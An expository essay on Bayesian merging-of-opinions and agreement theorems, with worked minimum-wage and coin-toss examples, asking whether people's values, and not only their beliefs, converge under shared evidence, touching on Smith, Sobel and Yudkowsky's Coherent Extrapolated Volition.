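# Bayesian merging and agreement theorems as models of value convergence

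## Beliefs, values and the hope that both converge

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how a rational person learns from evidence and acts on their beliefs. Two of its best-known results concern agreement between people's beliefs. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under certain conditions, people with different starting opinions will come to agree as they watch the same evidence. Robert Aumann proved that people with the same starting opinions cannot openly agree to disagree. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether anything similar holds for values, meaning what people want for its own sake.

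Suppose Ruth and Karl disagree about raising the minimum wage, though both want low-paid workers to be better off. Ruth expects a rise to lift their pay with few job losses, while Karl expects it to put so many of them out of work that poverty gets worse. If they found out who was right about the jobs, they would have little left to argue about. But they might instead agree on exactly what the rise would do and still disagree about whether it is a good idea, because one of them thinks higher pay justifies a few lost jobs and the other does not.

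In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, an essay first published in 1953, the economist Milton Friedman (1966) used the minimum wage to argue that disputes like Ruth and Karl's original one are the common kind. He guessed that disinterested citizens in the West, and especially in the United States, disagree about economic policy mostly because they predict different consequences, and that progress in economics could in principle remove such disagreements. That would leave differences in basic values, "differences about which men can ultimately only fight". The philosopher Charles Stevenson drew a similar line in ethics between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, he held that scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, and that this often helps resolve disagreements in attitude, though people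 who agree on every fact may still be in dispute.

Friedman offered his guess as an empirical claim, and the later evidence mostly goes against it. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American research universities. They asked the specialists about their policy opinions, their best estimates of the relevant economic quantities, and their values, such as how to weigh efficiency against equity. The economists' policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates. A survey like this can't show how much disagreement would remain if economists agreed on the estimates, and Friedman himself warned that people bend their predictions to suit the policies they already favour.

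The libertarian Cato Institute acknowledges in a retrospective that the minimum wage is still in dispute after hundreds of studies. When California set a $20 minimum for large fast-food chains, one group of economists estimated that employment in the sector fell by 2.7 per cent, or about 18,000 jobs. Supporters of minimum wages tend to quote the percentage, while opponents tend to quote the number of jobs. Both sides could accept the estimate and still disagree about how much the job losses matter.

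### A choice worked out in numbers

Decision theorists have a small vocabulary for pulling such disputes apart. A *state* is one complete way the world might be, and an *event* is a set of states, such as all those in which a higher minimum wage costs few jobs. A person's *prior* is the set of probabilities they hold before taking in some piece of evidence. When the evidence E arrives they *condition* on it, which means that their new probability for any event A, the *posterior*, equals their old probability for A given E:

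P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it for its own sake. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its outcomes across the states, weighted by the probability of each state. On this theory, a rational person picks the action with the highest expected utility.

For simplicity, suppose a wage rise will cost either few jobs or many. Ruth and Karl both assign a utility of 0 to leaving the wage alone, +10 to a rise that costs few jobs and −10 to a rise that costs many. Ruth thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the rise will cost few jobs, so its expected utility for her is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4. This is higher than 0, so she supports the rise. Karl puts the chance at only 30 per cent, so its expected utility for him is −4 and he opposes it. Since their utilities are identical, their disagreement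 comes entirely from their different beliefs about job losses.

Now some economists look at a rise in another city and find small losses. Suppose they had an 80 per cent chance of finding this if rises cost few jobs and a 20 per cent chance if rises cost many. Ruth's posterior for few losses is

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

and the same calculation takes Karl from 0.30 to 0.63. The rise is now worth about +2.6 to Karl, so he supports it too, even though he and Ruth are still 27 percentage points apart. If a second, independent study finds the same thing, they move to 0.97 and 0.87.

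### What it is that converges

Ruth and Karl agreed on what to do long before they agreed on how likely it was to work. Two more voters, Mina and Ivan, share Ruth's prior and read the same two studies as Ruth and Karl. Mina dreads unemployment and assigns a value of −40 to a wage rise that eliminates many jobs. Ivan objects to governments setting wages at all, so he values a rise at −5 even if few jobs are lost, and at −20 if many are.

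| Voter | Utility of a rise (few / many jobs lost) | Probability of few losses, before and after | Expected utility of a rise, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +10 / −10 | 0.70, then 0.97 | +4.0, then +9.5 |
| Karl | +10 / −10 | 0.30, then 0.87 | −4.0, then +7.5 |
| Mina | +10 / −40 | 0.70, then 0.97 | −5.0, then +8.7 |
| Ivan | −5 / −20 | 0.70, then 0.97 | −9.5, then −5.4 |

*Beliefs* converge when people's probabilities for the same events draw together, as Karl's and Ruth's do. *Choices* converge when people pick the same action. Mina comes to support the rise, though she dreads unemployment as much as before. *Values* converge only if people's utility functions become alike, and the utility functions in the table never change. Ivan would oppose the rise even if he were certain that it cost few jobs, because his expected utility would then be −5.

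Two people have the same values, in the sense that matters here, if they would rank every gamble over the outcomes in the same order. Karl and Mina differ in the risks they would accept. Karl supports a rise once he thinks the chance of few losses is above 50 per cent, whereas Mina needs it to be above 80 per cent. Mina's −40 does not mean that she would suffer four times as much as Karl, because the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

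Most confusion about convergence comes from mixing up these senses. When old opponents end up backing the same law, their values may seem to have converged, though a change in beliefs alone could explain the agreement, as with Mina. Something similar may explain much of today's moral agreement. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, argues that people with very different ultimate aims can easily agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, because these are useful for almost any aim. That agreement could disappear once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly, with some seeking pure pleasure and others the satisfaction of preferences. People make the opposite mistake when they treat a fight over a law as proof of a clash of values, although the two sides only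 expect different results.

### Who has expected values to converge

The hope is that as people become better informed and come to agree on the facts, they will also come to agree on what matters. This is a fairly modest claim if it is only about choices, since Karl and Mina both changed sides after two studies. It is a much stronger claim if it is about values, because something would have to change the utilities themselves. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes an especially demanding version, in which most people with power would accurately understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it.

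In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) based a proposal for artificial intelligence on a cautious form of this hope. He wanted a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world to begin from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". His simplest illustration involves only a mistaken belief. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfil his request without helping him. If Fred learned the truth, he would ask for box B, but he would want the diamond just as much as before.

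The rest of the proposal goes beyond the example of Fred's boxes. Suppose Fred hates a man called Steve and wants to kill him, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would extrapolate that second wish to a future Fred who is horrified at what he once wanted, and would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The phrase "grown up farther together" brings in other people. Yudkowsky did not want to model what each person would become alone, because people change one another by arguing and living together, and he thought some of those influences make them kinder.

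Yudkowsky did not assume that everyone's extrapolated wishes would converge. In his sketch, the AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed and leave options open where they diverged. If humanity's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. He thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand theory of morality for everyone to find, and he called it a real possibility that a selfish 80 per cent of humanity would outvote the other 20. He guessed that agreement would be most likely where the need was most obvious.

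The philosopher Michael Smith expected much more. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, he argued that a thing is desirable only if all fully rational agents would converge on wanting it. Full rationality meant, roughly, having no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, deliberating correctly, and having coherent desires. None of these conditions requires wanting any particular thing, so predicting that everyone who met them would want the same things was bold. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains that he meant every possible rational being, because agreement among the people who happen to exist could be an accident.

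Smith allowed for differences in taste. One person likes beer and another likes wine, but the beer drinker can agree that he would have reason to visit a good wine bar if he liked wine. Smith therefore predicted agreement about what to want in given circumstances, which include one's own likes and dislikes.

David Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replied that Smith had given no adequate reason to expect this convergence. Rational people might agree about what each person has reason to do and still want quite different things themselves. Smith's version of convergence would also require everyone to agree about which preferences are mere tastes, and to share all the others. Some people want to dress fashionably even when they don't feel like it, because they want to be that kind of person, while others consider fashion a mere taste, like a preference for a flavor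 of ice cream. Full rationality would have to remove this difference for their desires to converge.

Smith found encouragement in history, because moral argument tends to bring people into agreement and has settled disputes that once looked as hard to resolve as today's. Sobel answered that much of this agreement rested on false beliefs and faulty logic, or arose because potential objectors were in no position to object. Often the parties already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. History would support Smith only if it contained a series of cases in which facts and reasoning led radically different cultures to agree.

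Smith now calls his original defence of convergence a failure. To show why, he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each study the other's premises and revise their own views until everything fits. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who cares about total well-being, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who cares about principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Smith cannot say that either has reasoned badly without first assuming which of them has the right values. He still expects a narrower convergence, derived from what it takes to be an ideal agent. He argues that every such agent would want all agents to have the capacity to learn how to get what they want and to act on it, and would want not to interfere when others use that capacity. Beyond that, he now thinks people may differ in how they want to live.

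Ruth and Karl could both look at the employment figures, and they agreed beforehand on how likely each finding would be if rises eliminated few jobs or many. Singer and Scanlon have nothing like this. Aumann's theorem relies instead on a common prior, a single probability distribution from which everyone's present beliefs follow once each person conditions on what they privately know. If people's values are to converge in a similar way, what plays the part of the shared evidence or the common prior?

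## How shared evidence brings different priors together

Two studies brought Ruth and Karl's beliefs about the minimum wage much closer together, and more studies with the same result would have brought them closer still. Blackwell and Dubins showed in 1962 how generally this happens. Parmigiani (2012) summarized their result in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* by writing that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree given enough common data. The theorem defines both "agree" and "not too opinionated" exactly, and both definitions are more demanding than the everyday meanings.

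### Two opinions about one coin

Suppose Ruth and Karl put the studies aside and watch someone toss a bent coin. Neither knows how often it lands heads in the long run, but Ruth expects mostly heads and Karl mostly tails. Statisticians often describe such opinions with a *Beta distribution*, which spreads a person's probability over all the possible biases of the coin. Someone with the prior Beta(a, b) forecasts the next toss as if they had already seen a heads and b tails. After n real tosses with k heads, they add the real counts to the imaginary ones:

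probability of heads on the next toss = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic with the prior Beta(1, 8) and an optimist with the prior Beta(8, 1) who see the same coin tosses. Before the first toss, the sceptic gives heads a probability of about 0.11 and the optimist about 0.89. The simulated coin had a 65 per cent chance of heads, and after 600 tosses the sceptic's forecast was about 0.635 and the optimist's about 0.647.

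By then they agree almost perfectly about the next toss. Blackwell and Dubins had a stricter standard, which covers everything that could happen from then on: whether a run of 20 tails will ever come up, for example, or whether heads will make up more than half of the next million tosses. They measured disagreement by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between two people's probabilities for any single event:

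d(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A

Here P(A) is Ruth's probability for the event A, Q(A) is Karl's, and "sup" means taking the largest gap over all events. The distance is 0 when they give every event the same probability, and 1 when one of them is certain of some event that the other considers impossible.

Before the first toss, the distance is 0.99. Karl and Ruth disagree most about whether heads will come up less than half the time in the long run. Karl gives this a probability of 255/256 and Ruth gives it 1/256. After the 600 tosses, the distance is 0.23, and they disagree most about whether the long-run share of heads is below roughly 64.1 per cent. Karl thinks this is about 62 per cent likely and Ruth about 39 per cent.

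### What Blackwell and Dubins proved

To be "not too opinionated" in the theorem's sense is to avoid ruling out what the other person thinks possible. Karl's prior Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to Ruth's prior P (in symbols, Q ≪ P) if

P(A) = 0 implies Q(A) = 0, for every event A

Ruth can give an event a probability a million times lower than Karl does, but she can't give it exactly zero unless he does too.

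The theorem is then as follows. Suppose that Q ≪ P, and that Ruth and Karl both condition on the same observations x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Let dₙ be the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future at that point. Then, with Q-probability one, dₙ goes to zero as n grows. (Blackwell and Dubins also required well-behaved forecasts to exist after every possible stretch of data, which is automatic for coin tosses and ordinary measurements.)

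"With Q-probability one" means that Karl is certain that he and Ruth will end up agreeing, though Ruth may not be. In one of QuantEcon's exercises, one person is sure that the coin favours tails but has no idea by how much, while the other thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If Karl is the first person and Ruth the second, Ruth rules out nothing that Karl allows, so the theorem applies and he is certain that they will merge. Ruth thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance of it. If the coin favours heads, no number of tosses will convince Karl, and the distance between them will rise towards 1. For both people to be certain of merging, each prior must be absolutely continuous with respect to the other, as the two Beta priors are.

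Ruth can give some probability to every finite run of tosses and still not meet the condition. If she were certain that the coin was fair, she would give every run of 100 tosses the same tiny positive probability but rule out every long-run share of heads except one half. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) point out in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* that this makes the condition much stronger than it looks. Whenever Ruth is certain that some running average will settle at a particular value, Karl must be certain of it too, and this applies to every statistic that anyone could compute from the data.

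### Why their forecasts must merge

The usual proof follows a single number, the *likelihood ratio*. It is the probability that Karl gave in advance to the data so far, divided by the probability that Ruth gave to the same data:

Zₙ = Q(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ)

The ratio starts at 1. If the first toss is heads, it falls to (1/9) / (8/9) = 1/8, because Ruth thought heads eight times as likely as Karl did. If the first toss is tails, it rises to 8. By Ruth's probabilities, its expected value after one toss is

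8/9 × 1/8 + 1/9 × 8 = 1

which is exactly where it started. The same is true at every later toss. Mathematicians call a sequence like this, in which the expected next value always equals the present one, a *martingale*. The fortune of a gambler who makes only fair bets is another example.

A martingale that can't fall below zero has to settle down. If Zₙ kept swinging between 1 and 2 for ever, a gambler could buy whenever it fell to 1, sell whenever it rose to 2, and make an unlimited expected profit from fair bets, which is impossible. So Ruth is certain that Zₙ will approach some final value Z, and since Karl's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to hers, he is certain of it as well. For the two Beta priors, the final value depends only on the long-run share of heads, p:

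Z = ((1 − p) / p)⁷

If p is 0.65, Z is about 1/76. After 600 tosses in QuantEcon's simulation, Zₙ was about 1/59, meaning that the tosses had favoured Ruth's prior over Karl's by a factor of 59. With more tosses, this factor would level off at about 76, so even unlimited data can distinguish the two priors only to a limited degree.

Absolute continuity has a second use here. It guarantees that Z contains everything needed to turn Ruth's probabilities into Karl's, and that Zₙ is always Ruth's current expectation of Z. Write Eₙ for her expectation after n observations, and 1{A} for a quantity that equals 1 if A happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then Zₙ = Eₙ[Z], and Bayes' rule gives Karl's forecast as a reweighted version of Ruth's:

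Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ) = Eₙ[Z × 1{A}] / Zₙ

Ruth's own forecast is simply Eₙ[1{A}]. Subtracting it from Karl's gives the gap between them:

Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) = Eₙ[(Z − Zₙ) × 1{A}] / Zₙ

This gap is largest when A contains exactly those futures in which Z ends up above Zₙ. Because Zₙ is the average of Z, the possible movements above it and below it balance out, so the upward movements make up half of the total. The total variation distance is therefore

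dₙ = Eₙ[|Z − Zₙ|] / (2Zₙ)

So the distance between the two forecasts is half the movement Ruth still expects in the likelihood ratio, as a fraction of the ratio's present value. The distance is zero if no future observation could favour one person's opinion over the other's, because they must then be predicting the same things.

We still need to show that dₙ goes to zero. The denominator is not a problem, because Karl gives zero probability to Z being zero. His probability for that event is Ruth's expectation of Z counted only where Z is zero, which is zero. The numerator is harder, because even after Zₙ has almost stopped moving, Ruth might expect a lot of movement due to a tiny chance that Z is enormous. To deal with this, we split Z into the part up to some large number M and any excess above M. The part up to M is bounded, so as Ruth's estimate of it settles, the further movement she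 expects shrinks to zero. Her estimate of the excess approaches its true value, which is zero as long as M is bigger than Z. Since Z is finite, some M is always big enough, which completes the proof.

Miller and Sanchirico found this argument elegant but unintuitive, and offered another that uses bets. Suppose Ruth and Karl went on disagreeing forever by at least some fixed amount. Each time, they could make a bet that both expected to profit from. For example, if Ruth thought the chance of heads was 50 per cent and Karl thought it was 60 per cent, she could pay him $9 on heads and he could pay her $11 on tails, and each would expect to gain $1. Over an endless series of such bets, the law of large numbers would make Ruth certain that she would gain an average of $1 per bet, and Karl certain that he would. Ruth would then assign zero probability to Karl coming out ahead, which Karl was certain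 of, so Q would not be absolutely continuous with respect to P.

The converse also holds, as the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer first observed. Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction*, a doctoral dissertation, contains a short proof. Suppose Ruth rules out an event that Karl thinks 5 per cent likely. Ruth's probability for it stays at zero whatever she sees. Karl's probability may go up or down, but he expects it to be 5 per cent on average, so he can't be certain that the gap will close. As long as Ruth allows for every finite run of data that Karl allows for, Karl is certain of merging if and only if absolute continuity holds.

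### Why the whole future takes longer than the next toss

After n tosses, Ruth's and Karl's forecasts of the next toss differ by exactly 7 / (n + 9). For a coin with a 65 per cent chance of heads, the distance between their forecasts of all future tosses is roughly 5.85 / √n once n is large. QuantEcon calculated the figures for the distance after the first toss by averaging over all possible outcomes of the tosses.

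| Tosses | Gap between forecasts of the next toss | Distance between forecasts of the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.519 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.255 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.183 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.058 |

Ruth and Karl need about twice as many tosses to halve the gap between their predictions for the next toss, and about four times as many to halve the distance between their predictions for the whole sequence of future tosses.

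This is because a single toss is a poor test of small differences of opinion about the coin, while the long-run share of heads is a perfect one. After many tosses, each person's opinion about that share is close to a bell curve around their best guess. The overlap between the two curves depends on the gap between their centres relative to their width. After 600 tosses the gap is only about 0.012, but the curves have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so the gap still noticeably reduces their overlap. As the tosses continue, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the width in proportion to 1/√n, so the distance between the two opinions, which depends on the ratio of gap to width, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

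### A coin with one fixed bias

Strictly speaking, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply to the 600 tosses in the simulation, because they came from a coin with a bias of exactly 0.65. Ruth and Karl both spread their probability smoothly over all possible biases, so each gives zero probability to a long-run share of heads of exactly 0.65, just as a dart has no chance of hitting one exact point on a board. The theorem guarantees merging only outside some set of sequences to which Karl gives zero probability, and that set could include every sequence with a long-run share of 0.65.

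Ruth and Karl do merge in the simulation, but for a different reason, which is that their posteriors both approach the same bell curve around the observed share of heads, as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem predicts. To create a case that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers, QuantEcon drew the coin's bias at random from the sceptic's prior and then tossed the coin. Over 80 such simulations, the average distance was 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Merging was slowest for coins that landed heads less than 0.4 per cent of the time, because the optimist's prior gives such coins very little weight.

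Someone who knew the coin's bias would be certain that the long-run share of heads was 0.65, but Ruth and Karl would always give that a probability of zero. Their forecasts of the whole future therefore stay at a distance of 1 from that person's, even as Ruth's and Karl's forecasts merge with each other and their forecasts of the next toss approach 0.65.

### The limits of the guarantee

So two people can come to agree and still be wrong. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, note that Q can stand for the process that really generates the data instead of a second person's opinion. On that reading, Ruth's forecasts will become accurate if her prior doesn't rule out anything that could really happen. She meets this condition if she is choosing among a few hypotheses, gives each some probability, and one of them is true. But suppose she and Karl both assume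 the coin lands heads either 20 or 40 per cent of the time, when it actually does so 90 per cent of the time. They will both become convinced that the figure is 40 per cent.

Vovk (2024) notes in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* that the theorem, on a Bayesian reading, concerns only one person's beliefs. Karl's certainty that his and Ruth's opinions will merge follows from his own prior, so it may do little to reassure someone who thinks that prior is badly mistaken.

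The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and disagreement can grow before it shrinks. Another QuantEcon example has five possible states. One person gives each a probability of 1/5, while the other gives them 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, so they start at a distance of 0.2. They then learn whether the true state is one of the first two or one of the last three. If it is one of the first two, the distance rises to 0.5; otherwise it falls to about 0.17. Before learning this, the second person expects a distance of about 0.23, higher than the starting distance. Vovk knew of explicit bounds on how long two people can go on disagreeing about the next observation, but of none for disagreement about the whole future.

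Finally, the merging covers only events that the data stream could eventually settle. Suppose Ruth is 90 per cent sure that the coin's maker bent it on purpose, and Karl is only 10 per cent sure. If both think that the maker's intentions have no bearing on how the coin lands, no toss will change either opinion. Their forecasts of all future tosses will merge while they remain 80 percentage points apart about the maker. A hypothesis like this is *unidentified*, meaning that no amount of the available evidence can distinguish it from its rivals. As Liang (2022) explains in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, people can learn the value of an unknown quantity only if its different values lead to different patterns in the data, but their forecasts of future data can merge without this condition.

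The same limit matters for any version of the theorem about values. The theorem doesn't include utility functions, so it could bear on what people ultimately want only if claims about what is worth wanting were hypotheses that shared evidence could settle. Those claims may well be unidentified.

### What the theorem assumes

Any attempt to carry the result over to values has to replace or keep four assumptions.

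- Ruth and Karl see the same data, and both are certain of what they saw. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that evidence is never certain in this way. Vovk shows that if two forecasters never learn the outcomes for sure, they can hold very different opinions indefinitely without either of them losing a bet.
- Their priors overlap, in the sense of absolute continuity. The overlap has to extend to endless patterns in the data as well as to finite runs.
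- Their probabilities are *countably additive*, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events will happen is the sum of their separate probabilities. Leonard Savage's well-known axioms for rational choice don't require this. Pomatto and colleagues show that two people can satisfy those axioms, start with compatible opinions and still disagree persistently.
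- Both of them condition on everything they see. The formula for dₙ comes from applying Bayes' rule to both priors, so it no longer holds if Karl discounts the results he dislikes.

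## When shared evidence leaves Bayesians apart

When the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply, two people who both follow Bayes' rule can disagree forever, or end up disagreeing more than they did at first. So even if values converge the way beliefs do, that doesn't guarantee that people's values will converge.

### How one coin toss can divide two people

In a 1979 experiment, psychologists showed people the same conflicting studies on whether the death penalty deters crime. Those who disagreed at the outset ended up disagreeing more. One of the psychologists and a colleague later claimed that no sensible rule for handling evidence could produce this behaviour. Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that Bayes' rule can produce it.

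In their most striking example, a single coin toss makes two people disagree about something they had agreed on. Suppose a sealed box contains one ball. Ruth thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is red, and Karl thinks there is a 90 per cent chance. Someone then tosses a coin that both consider fair and unconnected to the ball. Say that the coin and the ball "match" if the coin lands heads and the ball is red, or the coin lands tails and the ball isn't red. Before the toss, Ruth and Karl both give a match a probability of 50 per cent. If the coin lands heads, a match requires a red ball, so Ruth's probability falls to 10 per cent and Karl's rises to 90. If it lands tails, they move just as far in the opposite directions, so both know before the toss that they will end up disagreeing about the match.

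Nielsen and Stewart give a general condition for this. Suppose that Ruth thinks A no more likely than Karl does. Evidence E lowers her probability for A and raises his exactly when

P(E | A) / P(E | not A) < 1 < Q(E | A) / Q(E | not A)

where P stands for Ruth's probabilities and Q for Karl's. Each side of this is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the person takes E to favour A. For heads and a match, Ruth's ratio is 1/9 and Karl's is 9. When they read the studies of the minimum wage, both had a ratio of 4, so the studies moved them in the same direction.

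The toss doesn't increase their overall disagreement. The total variation distance between them is 0.8 both before and after, because they already disagreed that much about the ball. After the toss, whether there is a match depends only on the ball's colour, so opening the box would make them agree about both the colour and the match.

People can even move apart on the question they care about while moving closer overall. In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two pollsters put a party's chance of winning an election at 46 and 58 per cent. Once the parties have picked their candidates, the estimates move to 33 and 67 per cent. Yet the total variation distance between the pollsters' beliefs falls from 0.63 to 0.33, because they no longer disagree about the candidates who dropped out. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) describe earlier models by Freeborn in which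 people's beliefs also grow more alike overall while diverging on the most prominent question.

Bayesians can also polarise on every issue at once. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows this with two voters who are unsure which economic and immigration policies are best, and who learn only that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative.

| Best policies | Liberal-leaning voter, before and after | Conservative-leaning voter, before and after |
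|---|---|---|
| Both liberal | 3/8, then 3/4 | 1/8, then 1/4 |
| Both conservative | 1/8, then 1/4 | 3/8, then 3/4 |
| One of each | 1/2, then 0 | 1/2, then 0 |

The liberal-leaning voter's probability that the liberal economic policy is best rises from 5/8 to 3/4, while the other voter's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. The same happens on immigration. If all later evidence is equally uninformative about which pair of policies is right, the split is permanent.

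But suppose two people are forecasting a single quantity, such as the number of jobs lost, and agree on how likely the evidence was for each possible number. Danenberg cites a proof by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff that the evidence then can't shift the whole of the lower forecast down and the whole of the higher one up. This kind of polarisation needs a second question, like the colour of the ball, that affects how each person reads the evidence.

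### Priors that do not overlap

Endless data would open the box, so to speak, if they eventually settled every question that Ruth and Karl had. Even then, Karl can be certain of merging with Ruth only if his prior is absolutely continuous with respect to hers. Nielsen and Stewart work out what he should expect if it is only partly so. Any prior Q splits into two parts:

Q = δQₐ + (1 − δ)Qₛ

Here Qₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to Ruth's prior P, while Qₛ gives probability one to an event to which P gives probability zero. δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of Karl's prior overlaps with Ruth's. If Ruth gives positive probability to every finite run of data that Karl does, Karl must give probability δ to merging with her and probability 1 − δ to the total variation distance between their updated probabilities rising to 1. He can't coherently give positive probability to the distance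 settling at 0.6, say, or oscillating forever. Nielsen and Stewart call this the Bayesian consensus-or-polarisation law.

The proof treats Karl's prior as if a biased coin flip had selected one of its two parts. With probability δ the coin lands on Qₐ, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees merging. Otherwise it lands on Qₛ, and Karl becomes convinced of something to which Ruth gives probability zero. Conditioning can never raise a probability of zero, so Ruth never comes to believe it.

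For example, suppose Ruth thinks every bias of a coin is equally likely. Karl thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the coin is perfectly fair, and otherwise agrees with her. Then δ is 0.7. If 1,000 tosses produce exactly 500 heads, Karl will be about 92 per cent sure that the coin is fair, while Ruth will still give that a probability of zero. But both will give the next toss a 50 per cent chance of heads. So two people can "polarise" in this sense and still agree on every forecast anyone could check in a lifetime.

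Nielsen and Stewart don't think we can say that rational people must have overlapping priors. When there are infinitely many possibilities of the kind that endless data create, no single prior overlaps with all the others, so it is unclear whose prior everyone should have to match. The philosopher John Earman suggests that agreeing on what has zero probability may be part of what makes a group a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make scientists' priors overlap by definition, but would not show whether actual researchers' priors do.

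Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, go further and argue that beliefs normally fail to merge. They imagine drawing two people at random from a population and showing them the same endless sequence of zeros and ones. Under their assumptions, the two have no chance of coming to agree even about the next digit. Each will almost surely be certain of something that the other considers impossible.

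This depends on what it means to draw a prior at random. Miller and Sanchirico picture all possible sequences as a tree that branches at every digit. A prior is then just a list of probabilities, one for each branch. The simplest way to draw a prior is to pick each of these numbers independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Their theorem is more general, and requires one of two things along each path through the tree:

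- People's probabilities for the next digit never bunch up around particular values, however far along the path they are.
- A person's probabilities at distant points on the path are nearly independent of each other, and people's probabilities continue to vary.

Two populations illustrate these conditions. In the first, each person is certain that the digits come from a coin with some exact bias, and the biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two people drawn from this population will never believe in exactly the same bias. In the second, each person's probability for a one is randomly set to either 1/3 or 2/3 at every branch. Two people drawn from this population will differ by 1/3 about half the time, forever.

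Nobody in either population learns from how often ones have come up. The people in one are too certain to learn, and the forecasts of those in the other have no connection to what came before. If we instead draw people with Beta priors, like the ones Ruth and Karl had about the bent coin, their forecasts all approach the observed share of ones, so they bunch up around that value and stop varying. Both conditions fail, and the theorem doesn't apply. Miller and Sanchirico acknowledge that the right notion of randomness is open to debate and that some restriction is necessary, since a population in which everyone had the same prior would always agree. Their result is best read as showing that Bayes' rule alone doesn't bring people together. Agreement also requires some assumption about their priors, and Miller and Sanchirico want economists to justify any such assumption with evidence about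 how people think.

### When people disagree about what the data indicate

Ruth and Karl can have overlapping priors and unlimited data and still disagree about the minimum wage if they are unsure how far to trust the studies. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) analyse this situation in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. Suppose that each study reports either small or large job losses, and that after endless studies Ruth and Karl both learn the share ρ that reported small losses. To infer from ρ whether a wage rise actually causes small losses, they also need a view about what ρ would be if the losses were small and what it would be if they were large.

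Let f(p | few) be the density that describes Ruth's opinion about the share of studies that would report small losses if few jobs were really lost, and f(p | many) the density for the case where many were lost. If r of the first n studies report small losses, the probability of those results given few losses is

∫ pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ f(p | few) dp

As n grows, pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ becomes a narrow spike around the observed share. The only value of the density that still matters is the one at the spike, so the integral approaches f(ρ | few) times the area of the spike. The calculation for many losses has the same area in it, which cancels when we apply Bayes' rule. If π was Ruth's prior probability of few losses, her final probability is therefore

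π f(ρ | few) / [π f(ρ | few) + (1 − π) f(ρ | many)]

If both densities are above zero at ρ, this probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Further studies can't change it, because they only reveal ρ, which she already knows.

Now suppose that Ruth and Karl both start at 50 per cent. Ruth broadly trusts the researchers, and her densities are 2p for few losses and 2(1 − p) for many. Karl suspects that campaigners pay for reassuring studies when the losses are bad, so his densities are the other way round. Suppose that 80 per cent of the studies report small losses. For Ruth, the densities at 0.8 are 1.6 and 0.4, so her final probability of few losses is

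(0.5 × 1.6) / (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8

and by the same calculation Karl's is 0.2. They reach 0.75 and 0.25 after just ten studies, if eight of them report small losses, and more studies take them the rest of the way.

Ruth and Karl never disagree about the studies themselves. Both start out thinking every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and they always make identical forecasts of future studies. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem holds, since the distance between their forecasts is zero throughout, but it doesn't cover the question they were arguing about.

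Acemoglu and colleagues show that this problem can persist even if Ruth and Karl are almost sure how reliable the studies are. Suppose Ruth is 99.9 per cent sure that the share of studies that get the answer right is within a quarter of a percentage point of 75 per cent. Karl is just as sure that it is within a quarter of a point of 76 per cent. Each leaves a 0.1 per cent chance that the studies are uninformative, in which case any share is equally likely. If exactly 75 per cent of the studies report small losses, Ruth takes this as evidence of about 200,000 to 1 that few jobs are lost. For Karl, 75 per cent is outside the range he expected, so he concludes that the studies are uninformative and stays at 50 per cent. Before seeing any studies, each is almost certain of learning the truth and almost certain that the other will not.

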